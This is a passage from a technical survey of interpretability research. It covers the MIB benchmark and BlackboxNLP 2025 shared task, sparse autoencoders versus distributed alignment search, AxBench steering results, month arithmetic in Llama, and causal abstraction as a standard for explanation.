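In late 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB's data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and one team entered two methods for locating variables.

Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the connection scores of four existing circuit-finding methods and got the highest CPR on several tasks. For name completion in GPT-2, they scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so the winning circuits gave the right answer a much larger lead over the wrong one than GPT-2 itself does. Arad and colleagues found no clear overall winner, and many entries covered only the smaller models.

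Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues improved the step that turns scores into a circuit by recomputing the scores on resampled data and dropping connections whose effect changed sign. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), they used different combinations of techniques for the two metrics, because keeping harmful connections improves CMD but worsens CPR. Their CMD was among the best for most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching.

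Lea Hirlimann and colleagues submitted the two entries for locating variables, which added non-linear steps to DAS. The simpler one passes the features through a function that squashes large values, and the other adds a small neural network during training. On Llama, the simpler one raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%. On the carry variable it scored 53%, against 54% for DAS. Sutter and colleagues had shown that a non-linear map can find features that the model doesn't have, and Arad and colleagues warned of this and called for further checks. The extra network hardly improved on the simpler version, so its added flexibility does not explain most of the gain.

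The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers were still using MIB's scores in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used them on Llama-3.1 to test RelP, an attribution method that can replace integrated gradients. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reported results comparable to those of attribution patching on MIB's two circuit metrics.

*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) shows how much the choice of metric matters. It compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with an earlier one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. It reports that MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot. On 1 − CMD, where a perfect total would be 12, JuntaLearner's circuits score 9.1 and MAttr's score 1.0. Judged by CPR alone, MAttr would seem to find better circuits, although its circuits behave much less like the model.

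On the variable track, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tested MFA, which divides activation space into regions and gives each its own directions. MFA learns the regions without labels, and the researchers then used a learned mask to choose among its components, as the MIB team had done for SAEs. MFA did better than DAS on the continent variable and came within two points of it on the remaining tasks in Llama-3.1 8B. The optimal transport method of Chang and colleagues came within 3.5 points of full DAS on the multiple-choice task in Gemma without gradients.

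### Whether the scoring favours DAS

DAS learns a subspace by making interchange interventions succeed, and RAVEL and MIB then score DAS by how often these interventions succeed. Critics can fairly say that these benchmarks favor DAS because they test it on what it was trained to do. The MIB team largely concedes this. They call DAS's lead unsurprising, since no other method in the comparison uses the high-level model to learn its features, and they treat its score as a ceiling for judging methods that work without labels.

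This criticism applies to some comparisons more than others. In MIB, the masks over neurons, PCA directions and SAE features are all trained on the effects of swaps too, so a difference in supervision can't explain why SAE features do no better than neurons. It could in RAVEL, where the mask over neurons was trained on swaps but a classifier selected the SAE features.

Supervision also doesn't fully explain why DAS beats the mask over neurons, since both train for the same result. DAS can choose any directions, whereas the mask can only switch neurons on or off. In Llama-3.1, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the mask has 4,096 adjustable numbers and DAS has that many for every dimension of its subspace. Some of this freedom is useful if models spread variables over many neurons. But CausalGym's control tasks show that DAS also uses some of it to force outputs, and neither RAVEL nor MIB's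 main tables subtract this effect from the scores.

The scoring has a reasonable defence. Researchers have to intervene on a subspace to test the claim that a network uses it to store a variable, so a method that ignores the effects of interventions is optimising for something else. RAVEL's scores come from entities or templates that the methods had not trained on, and MIB's private test set for name completion contains new names. A method that had only memorised how to force particular answers would do badly on these tests, but a general way of steering the output would still pass.

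A score that didn't depend on the same kind of swap would help. The circuit track has one for the small transformer that researchers trained to carry out the name-completion circuit, where a method's score depends on how well it ranks the true connections above the others. Running every swap exactly had the best CMD for name completion in GPT-2, but it scored only 0.28 on this transformer, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A version of attribution patching scored 0.81. The variable track has no such network. Researchers could build one with interchange intervention training, but they would have to decide where to put the variables. Placing them in individual neurons would favour the masks, and placing them in a rotated subspace would favour DAS.

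The carry variable raises a harder problem, because nobody knows whether Llama has one. If it doesn't, a low IIA is the right result, and a method that scored higher would be creating the variable instead of finding it. The MIB team wrote that beating their baselines on this task would take "genuine progress", but a sufficiently flexible map could also beat them. A leaderboard ranked by IIA gives no credit for concluding that the variable isn't there.

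## Starting from a hypothesis or from the data

All the Stanford methods are hypothesis-driven, meaning they start with an algorithm that the researcher hopes to find in the network. Similarly, every method in MIB's track for causal variables looks for a variable that a person has already defined, such as the carry in addition. In discovery-driven work, a program breaks a network into parts without a hypothesis about what the parts should be, and people or language models name them afterwards. The main tools for discovery-driven work are automated circuit search and the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

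Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a direct alternative to distributed alignment search (DAS). Both produce directions in activation space that researchers can treat as units. DAS finds these directions using an algorithm's predictions, while an SAE uses only the statistics of the activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE rewrites an activation vector *x* as a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

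*z* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

where σ sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and the matching column of *W*_dec is its direction. Training on activations from a large body of text adjusts the matrices to reduce

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *z*)

which penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once.

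Suppose the activations have only two numbers and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the version with two features and 0.1 for the version with one. If vectors like this are common in the data, training will therefore favour a feature for the diagonal direction, even though it aligns with neither neuron.

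An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Researchers usually show a language model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and ask what the texts have in common. This procedure changes nothing inside the network, so the label, like a probe, describes when the feature is active but doesn't establish what it does.

### What each approach can find

A hypothesis written in advance can be shown to be wrong. The Alpaca team could treat low scores as evidence against two of its four algorithms because each algorithm specified beforehand which answer every swap should give. An algorithm also narrows the search, since researchers can look for one variable in a large model without cataloguing the rest.

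Researchers who start from a hypothesis find only what they have supposed, and a network may solve a task in a way that no person would. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue for discovery with an example from Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, and further interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. Few people would have thought to look for a planned rhyme there. Researchers can also use the same features to study many other questions, and training them requires no labels.

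Discovery typically fails when researchers give a plausible name to a feature that does not control the behaviour the name suggests. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found such a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. It is active on forms of the word "primary", so "primary" seems the obvious label. But when they strengthened the feature moderately, the model wrote an ordinary sentence about a teacher. When they strengthened it a lot, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature responds to the word "primary" but does not make the model write it.

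Peng and colleagues point out that researchers can check the concepts an SAE suggests, so an unreliable feature does less harm in a search for ideas than in a tool that has to work every time. A wrong hypothesis can also lead to a better one. Li and colleagues, for example, used the pattern of failed swaps in GPT-2 to find a variable they had left out. This works only if the original hypothesis is close enough to the truth for its failures to be informative.

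### SAE features as places for a variable

If SAE features are good units, researchers should be able to find a hypothesised variable among them. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested this with cities from RAVEL, checking whether some features hold a city's country without its continent, and others the reverse.

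GPT-2 small knows little geography, so they put five examples in every prompt and kept only the 40 single-token cities whose country and continent the model knew. They trained a mask on four SAEs published by other researchers to select which features to swap between cities. They trained the same kind of mask over neurons as a baseline and used the DAS score as the target. The table shows the scores for country swaps. As in RAVEL, each score combines how well the swap changes the country and how well it preserves the continent.

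| Units for the swap | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo's two SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

Several of these results are no better than leaving the network alone, which would score about 50 or a little more. This is partly because an SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 vector with the SAE's reconstruction and swapped nothing, GPT-2 kept 95% of its knowledge about the countries with OpenAI's SAE, 56% with Bloom's and 1% with one of Apollo's. Low scores for the last two are therefore weak evidence of whether their features separate country from continent.

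In layer 1, swapping the country features of OpenAI's SAE changed the country correctly 95% of the time but preserved the continent only 51% of the time. Swapping neurons gave 96% and 46%, so the SAE separated the two facts only slightly better than the neurons did.

The gap between DAS and the other methods is less certain. Chaudhary and Geiger used the same 40 cities for the training and test swaps to give the SAEs their best chance. This also helps DAS, which is flexible enough to have fitted these particular cities. The comparison of SAE features with neurons doesn't have this problem, and MIB later found that the two also perform about equally in larger models.

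### AxBench

The GPT-2 study covered two facts about cities. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for these models, so each had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it.

For each concept, a language model wrote responses that express it, and these became the positive half of 144 training examples. The methods then faced two tasks. One was to detect the concept in new passages, including hard cases that use a related word in a different sense. The other was to steer Gemma, that is, to make it work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A judge, also a language model, rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, on whether it followed the instruction, and on fluency. The steering score is the harmonic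 mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. A method that makes Gemma mention the bridge in every sentence and ignore the question therefore scores poorly.

The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Both columns show averages over two layers in each model.

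| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking Gemma to include the concept worked best, and the SAEs did worse than even the difference between two averages. The last two rows also support the Stanford group's older point about probes. The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but could hardly steer. Choosing a better detector among the SAE features raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

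Two aspects of the design limit what we can conclude from the scores. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so the generated passages probably contain words that give away the answer. And if a label describes its SAE feature badly, the SAE loses points for not producing a concept the feature never represented. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. The automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts, so the SAEs' poor results are partly due to the labels.

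The comparison with prompting is important for controlling a model but less informative about explaining one. A prompt can get Gemma to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge without showing where or how Gemma represents it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, is therefore the more interesting rival to the SAE.

### Supervised dictionaries

ReFT-r1 descends from DAS by way of LoReFT. It learns a single direction *w* for each concept and uses it for both tasks. A token's detection score is its activation's component along *w*, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method also adds *w* to every token's activation:

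*h*_new = *h* + (average of the *k* highest detection scores in the text) × *w*

Gradient descent adjusts *w* to make responses containing the concept more probable. A penalty on the remaining scores keeps them low on tokens unrelated to the concept. The same direction therefore has to both detect the concept and cause the model to express it.

Wu and colleagues then trained a direction for each of the roughly 16,000 concepts on Gemma Scope's list, producing a dictionary as large as an SAE's. They call this supervised dictionary learning, and Stanford NLP lists the dictionaries for both sizes of Gemma 2 among its public releases. Adding a new concept doesn't require retraining the rest, and the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent to generate.

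A supervised dictionary can contain only concepts that someone has listed. In this case the list came from SAEs, which did worse on the benchmark than the supervised dictionary. Wu and colleagues say the two approaches can complement each other. Both kinds of dictionary provide possible variables but no rules that connect them, so neither is a causal model.

### What SAE researchers answered

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov blamed the choice of features. They distinguish input features, like the one for "primary", from output features, which push the model toward particular words. To tell them apart, they convert a feature's direction directly into scores for the next word and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience,"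 strengthen the feature, and measure how probable the listed tokens become.

Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. A feature in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, although its input score for the same words was 0. The table gives the steering scores on AxBench's concepts for the larger Gemma 2.

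| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only output scores of 0.1 or more | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

SAEs come close to the supervised methods after filtering, but the filter accounts for only part of the gain. In layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came from rerunning the SAEs with Arad and colleagues' own steering procedure, before any filtering. The filter also discards features along with the concepts they represent, so the average over the remaining concepts is not quite comparable with the other methods' averages over all 500. It doesn't help someone who needs one of the discarded concepts.

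Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed SAEs' weak steering results to the features' labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched each SAE feature to the tag that best fits the posts on which it is active. With the best 50 matches from each forum, steering in Gemma 2 came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA but stayed below prompting. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. The labels fitted the features' effects almost as well when they left out the output score, which suggests that a good label often matches what a feature does. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, useful for research but less so in products.

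Their concepts differed from AxBench's, and they kept only the features that best matched a tag, so their scores come from an easier set. Prompting also did better than their method. The more basic problem is that both replies reintroduce supervision. Jørgensen and Hansen need labelled posts, and Arad and colleagues select features by intervening on them. The output score needs only one extra run per feature and no concept labels, but it is a causal test of the kind the Stanford group had asked for.

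Researchers were still looking for ways to choose features in the second half of 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. It suggests adding features with similar directions, since SAEs often split one concept among several features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) try to predict from the SAE's weights alone how hard one must push a feature to get a given effect. The crowdedness of the feature's neighbourhood gives some indication, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, it predicted whether a feature could steer at all, but not which responsive features needed a harder push, and it was less useful in deep layers.

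### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but limit their scope to tasks like detection and steering, where the user names a concept and the method has to act on it. They give reasons to expect SAEs to lose to other methods on these tasks. SAE features contain less information than the activations they are computed from, so a classifier trained on the activations has an advantage. Another group's comparison on 113 classification tasks supported this. Gemma was also trained to follow instructions, which favours prompting. According to Peng and colleagues, results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority.

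They argue that SAEs are strong when the goal is to discover which concepts matter rather than to study a concept chosen in advance. For example, someone who wants to know which qualities of a headline attract readers can't train a supervised direction for each quality without first having a list. An SAE provides a list that is short enough to search but still long enough to include unexpected qualities.

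This distinction explains most of the evidence so far. A variable in a high-level model is a known concept, so on this view SAEs should do poorly at the task Chaudhary and Geiger set them, and they did. But the distinction leaves out a step that matters for causal abstraction, because the position paper's examples of success depend on later tests of what was discovered. "Rabbit" became evidence of planning only when it was treated as a hypothesis and confirmed by interventions.

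### Arithmetic with months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how a hypothesis about a large model can arise when researchers' expectations fail. The team, from Goodfire and several universities with Geiger as a joint senior author, asked how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

Language models represent the months on a circle, and small networks trained on modular addition, where counting restarts after a fixed number, compute with angles. An obvious guess was therefore that Llama starts at August and moves six steps around a circle of twelve.

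Two observations counted against this. On a circle, passing December is no harder than any other step, but Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12 and only 55% when it was higher. Using probes, the team found the circle at the token that names the month, but at the final token, where the model writes its answer, it did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues wrote a causal model with three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They trained DAS for each variable at every layer, and did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=". The table shows interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in percent at layer 18, in subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions.

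| Task | Start, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

In all four tasks, the answer emerged in the MLP of layer 18. This similarity suggested a new hypothesis, that Llama adds August and six as ordinary numbers (8 + 6 = 14) and later converts 14 to February.

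The DAS results could not confirm this because, within the months task, a subspace that holds 14 and a subspace that holds "February" give the same output after every swap. The team therefore swapped between tasks, where the two possibilities lead to different predictions. They joined the subspaces that DAS had already found, one from each task.

- From sums to months: swapping in the state from "6+8=" should make Llama answer a question about months with "February". At layer 18 such swaps worked at least 40% of the time for each kind of question, and for months about as often as Llama is right without a swap.
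- From months to sums: swapping in the state from "six months after August" should make Llama complete a sum with 14. It gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never became more likely to name a month.

The second kind of swap also distinguishes questions that have the same answer. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" both give March, but their sums are 3 and 15, and after the swap Llama completed the addition prompts with different numbers. The swap also helps to explain Llama's mistakes. On questions about months that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

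These swaps are stronger evidence than the IIA scores. There are only 98 possible weekday questions, so the same ones could appear in both the training and test pairs for DAS. But the subspaces were not trained to work in another task.

The weekday results are weaker evidence because the researchers adjusted the hypothesis to fit them. Swaps into ordinary sums gave numbers that were 4 too high, so the team counted Monday as 5 instead of 1. In another experiment they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, because this gave the most consistent results. They call this messy and don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. They also leave open how the model converts a sum to a month, and they studied only one model.

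### Joining the two

Once DAS had found the subspace for the answer, Feucht and colleagues looked at which neurons write to it. In layer 18's MLP, 28 neurons, or about 0.2%, stood out. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. The team then examined when each of the 28 is active and found that they respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24, so it tracks the last digit. Here the hypothesis came first and narrowed the search to a set small enough to inspect one by one.

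Finding features first and then testing them has worked less well so far. SAE features come with suggested names, but they were no better than neurons for locating variables in GPT-2 and in MIB. However, MFA, which also learns without labels, came close to DAS.

Some programs also propose the hypothesis. Peng and colleagues describe one by Rajiv Movva and others that trains an SAE on representations of texts, selects the features that predict an outcome, and has a language model describe each one. For news headlines, it produces statements of the form "headlines that contain this concept get more engagement". It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. Each hypothesis covers one concept in a collection of texts, while a high-level model of a network also needs rules for combining its variables.

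Lindsey and colleagues' account of how a language model adds 36 and 59 is closer to such a model. They found one feature for a last digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50, which together lead to 95. Written as an algorithm, the account has two intermediate variables, and a swap can test its predictions. If the last digit comes from a run on 22 + 14 and the rough size still comes from 36 + 59, the language model should answer 96.

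## Which claims count as explanations under the causal standard

The Stanford group counts the account of how a language model adds 36 and 59 as a possible explanation because it implies what the model would answer if one of the two intermediate results it names were different. Geiger and colleagues argue for this standard at the start of their general theory.

1. For many purposes, explaining a model's prediction means giving its causes, the facts that would have changed the prediction had they been different.
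2. The weights and activations contain all these causes, but people can't understand the model by reading them.
3. People can understand an algorithm whose variables stand for familiar concepts.
4. So a good explanation is an algorithm of this kind that matches the causal structure of the network, and causal abstraction defines what a match is.

The qualification "for many purposes" is needed. BERT failed on MoNLI's negated sentences because its training data had almost no examples that required reasoning about "not". That is a good explanation, but no abstraction of the finished network would include it. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, also deny that explaining a system by its computations is a kind of causal explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, acknowledge this disagreement and start from the causal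 view.

The claim that weights don't give understanding holds for large trained networks but not for all networks. A short formula describes everything the hand-built network for hierarchical equality does, and a patient reader could work out the formula from the weights. Whether an algorithm is easier to understand also depends on the reader. The theory tests only whether the algorithm matches the network, so the researcher has to make sure that the algorithm is intelligible.

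### How much detail

We can describe a cause too narrowly or too broadly. When Yablo's bird, which pecks at anything red, pecks at something crimson, "crimson" is too narrow because the bird would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Coloured" is too broad because the bird would not have pecked at blue.

Interchange interventions can detect both mistakes. Suppose the proposed variable in Alpaca's price task is whether the price exceeds the lower limit. If the original price is above the limit, swapping in the value from another price above it should change nothing. If the answer does change, the algorithm has merged prices that the network treats differently, and the description is too broad. Swapping in the value from a price below the limit should change the answer whenever the original price also passes the other check. A variable that recorded the exact price would pass these tests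 too, but most of its distinctions would make no difference to the answer, so it is too specific, like "crimson".

The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the question. If the bird pecks harder at crimson than at scarlet, "red" explains why it pecked but not how hard. The conclusion also depends on which targets the experimenter tries. An experimenter who showed the bird only crimson and blue targets could not tell whether it responds to crimson specifically or to red in general.

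### A circuit that matches too easily

Matching an algorithm may not be enough for an explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality. The usual algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In their circuit, one internal part, *D*₁, records whether the first pair is equal, and the other, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies *D*₂ and does not depend on *D*₁.

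| First pair | Second pair | *D*₁ | *D*₂ and output | Do *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | True | True | yes |
| equal | unequal | True | False | no |
| unequal | equal | False | False | yes |
| unequal | unequal | False | True | no |

No part of the circuit compares the second pair on its own, but the last column always gives the result of that comparison. A researcher can therefore define the missing variable as "*D*₁ and *D*₂ agree". The researcher can also intervene on the algorithm's variables, though this is awkward. To make the first pair count as unequal, the researcher sets *D*₁ to False and rewires *D*₂ to be True exactly when the second pair is unequal. The output then matches the algorithm's prediction.

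Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit implements the algorithm if we allow such translations. They think we are reluctant to say so because we also want a good explanation to let us predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can solve the task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child uses the usual algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, because only the comparison within the pair involves new material. The odd circuit gives us no such reason to expect success in new cases.

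An account of explanation based only on interventions would have to count the lookup tables behind the triviality theorem as explanations, because they give perfect control over the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this point and add prediction as a separate test of how good an explanation is.

### Probes and attention maps

The same paper lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests the first condition and an interchange intervention tests the second.

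Probe results carry less weight under the causal standard, but probes are still useful because researchers can test the subspace that a linear probe finds by swapping values in it, as CausalGym did.

In his talk, Geiger dismissed visualizations along with probes. For language models, the most familiar visualizations are attention maps, which show how strongly each token position draws on the others. He did not discuss them separately, but a position with a high weight may have little effect on the model's output. An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector from the position it reads, so a head that puts a weight of 0.9 on "not" takes almost nothing from it if the vector there is close to zero. Later layers may also make little use of what the head writes. Researchers can check for both by intervening on the connection.

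### Written descriptions of neurons

In 2023 Steven Bills and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They then had GPT-4 use each description to predict how active the neuron would be on ten text samples, and graded the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions are true. Following the practice of formal semantics, they treated a description's meaning as the set of strings it describes. The description is then true when the neuron is active on all of these strings and on no others.

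"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" tested a sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had a grade of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. GPT-3.5 produced 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that their descriptions covered. The neuron described as "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The team also searched a large body of text for strings that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. The descriptions covered 50% of these strings.

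GPT-4's grades were almost unrelated to these results (correlation −0.1). Five of the ten text samples were ones on which the neuron was most active, and the other five were random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000" and "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random samples contains "2001" and so exposes the mistake is about 0.5%.

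This test may be somewhat too strict, because it counts any activity above zero. A description could be right about when a neuron is strongly active and still do badly. OpenAI's team had claimed only that a high grade meant the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

In the second, causal test, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on a described concept, such as completing "The capital of Canada is" for locations or converting miles to kilometres for numbers. They swapped neurons' activity between prompts and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They compared three ways of choosing the neurons: by the grades of the relevant descriptions, at random, and by how closely a neuron's activity tracked the concept in the test prompts.

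On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing at random. On numbers it did better, but still far worse than choosing by activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. A purely correlational method found these neurons and the descriptions didn't help to find them, although the correlational method had the advantage of using the test prompts. The result is stronger evidence against these descriptions than against using correlation to decide where to look.

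Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron whose swap changed an answer as predicted, so part of the failure may come from using single neurons as units. They also blamed the vague language of the descriptions. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark, and more than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If nobody can say which strings a description covers, no experiment can refute it. The team suggested writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. A high-level model is already this precise, since each of its variables has a fixed list of values and a rule.

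### Older methods in the new vocabulary

Many methods that other researchers had developed for their own purposes also met the causal standard. In the talk, Geiger said that everything in mechanistic interpretability fits within causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues try to show this by describing each method with its own small high-level model.

| Method | High-level model | What the method leaves untested |
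|---|---|---|
| LIME, which fits a readable model to a network's answers near one input | The input causes the output | Everything inside the network |
| Activation patching, when used to test whether a component passes on an effect | The input affects the output only through that component | What the component's values mean |
| Ablation | The input and an on-off switch cause the output | How the network uses what the switch removes |
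| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | None, only new coordinates for the activations | Which concepts the features stand for |
| Steering | A variable that the researcher sets by adding a vector | Whether the network ever sets it in the same way |

Some interpretability methods fit the causal abstraction framework better than others. Activation patching is usually an interchange intervention under another name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would be an exact change of coordinates only if it reconstructed the activations perfectly, which never happens in practice. Steering fits only if the researcher pairs the high-level variable with added vectors instead of values from real inputs.

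If a new technique changes activations in an unfamiliar way, someone can define a mapping that fits it into the causal abstraction framework, as Geiger and colleagues did for steering. Because the framework can accommodate every method, it can't be used to predict which methods will work. Its unification of the field is therefore mostly a vocabulary for describing methods.

Causal abstraction can still be useful as a vocabulary, for example by showing what a method can't establish. Suppose a group of activations has the same value for every input. Swapping it between inputs does nothing, but adding a vector to it may change the output greatly. As Geiger and colleagues note, successful steering therefore doesn't show how the network normally reasons. Ablation can similarly show that a network uses a concept but not how, because the high-level model for ablation has a switch but no variable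 for the concept.

The shared terms also made measurement possible. RAVEL could rank probes, SAEs and distributed alignment search (DAS) on one scale because all supply features that researchers can swap. These comparisons produced new findings, such as that SAE features performed poorly. But the ranking uses the Stanford group's measure, and some methods had different aims. LIME's developers considered it an advantage that LIME gives the same explanation for any two models with the same behaviour. Someone who only needs to know which words led to a rejected application may not care how the network works internally.

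### An algorithm that fits some inputs

Few algorithms fit a large network on every input. A partial explanation is more useful if it comes with a rule for when it applies. The group's 2020 result on MoNLI lacked such a rule.

Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a new input belongs to the group on which a hypothesized algorithm works. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question like "Who filled a cup?" They hypothesized that the model finds the position of the right statement and then retrieves the name from it. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swap test in both directions.

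The hypothesis held when the right statement was one of the first three or the last in the list, and failed when it was in the middle. Among inputs chosen by this rule alone, swaps succeeded 90% of the time. Choosing inputs with a classifier that used SAE features raised this to 98%, but the classifier's rule is harder to state. The hypothesis restricted by the simple rule is a real explanation with a limited scope, since swaps between different positions should change the answer.

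Li and colleagues also report a weaker result. They trained a version of DAS to isolate the language spoken in a city, and it succeeded on only 14.3% of held-out swaps in Llama-3.1 8B. They found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities within which about 98% of swaps succeeded, and they conclude that the method had reduced the attribute to a few coarse clusters. The high scores within each cluster don't show that the subspace holds the language, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, and a subspace that the model ignored would do just as well.

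Researchers can also combine several partial algorithms, as Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Geiger proposed in 2025. But with enough algorithms, each covering a few inputs, almost any network would have an accurate description. A combination explains more than a list of results only if it uses far fewer algorithms than the number of inputs it covers.

A more accurate algorithm isn't always a better explanation. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality except that it treats one pair of unequal objects as equal. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, while the usual algorithm doesn't. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the usual algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network answers wrongly because it misrepresents this pair. If the exception is part of the algorithm, the network has followed the algorithm correctly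 and there is no mistake to explain. Their third condition for representation, the possibility of error, therefore sometimes requires preferring a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one.

### Inputs nobody has tested

An abstraction can also match the network on every tested input and still describe its computation incorrectly. The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* makes this objection with an example in which two inputs are always equal.

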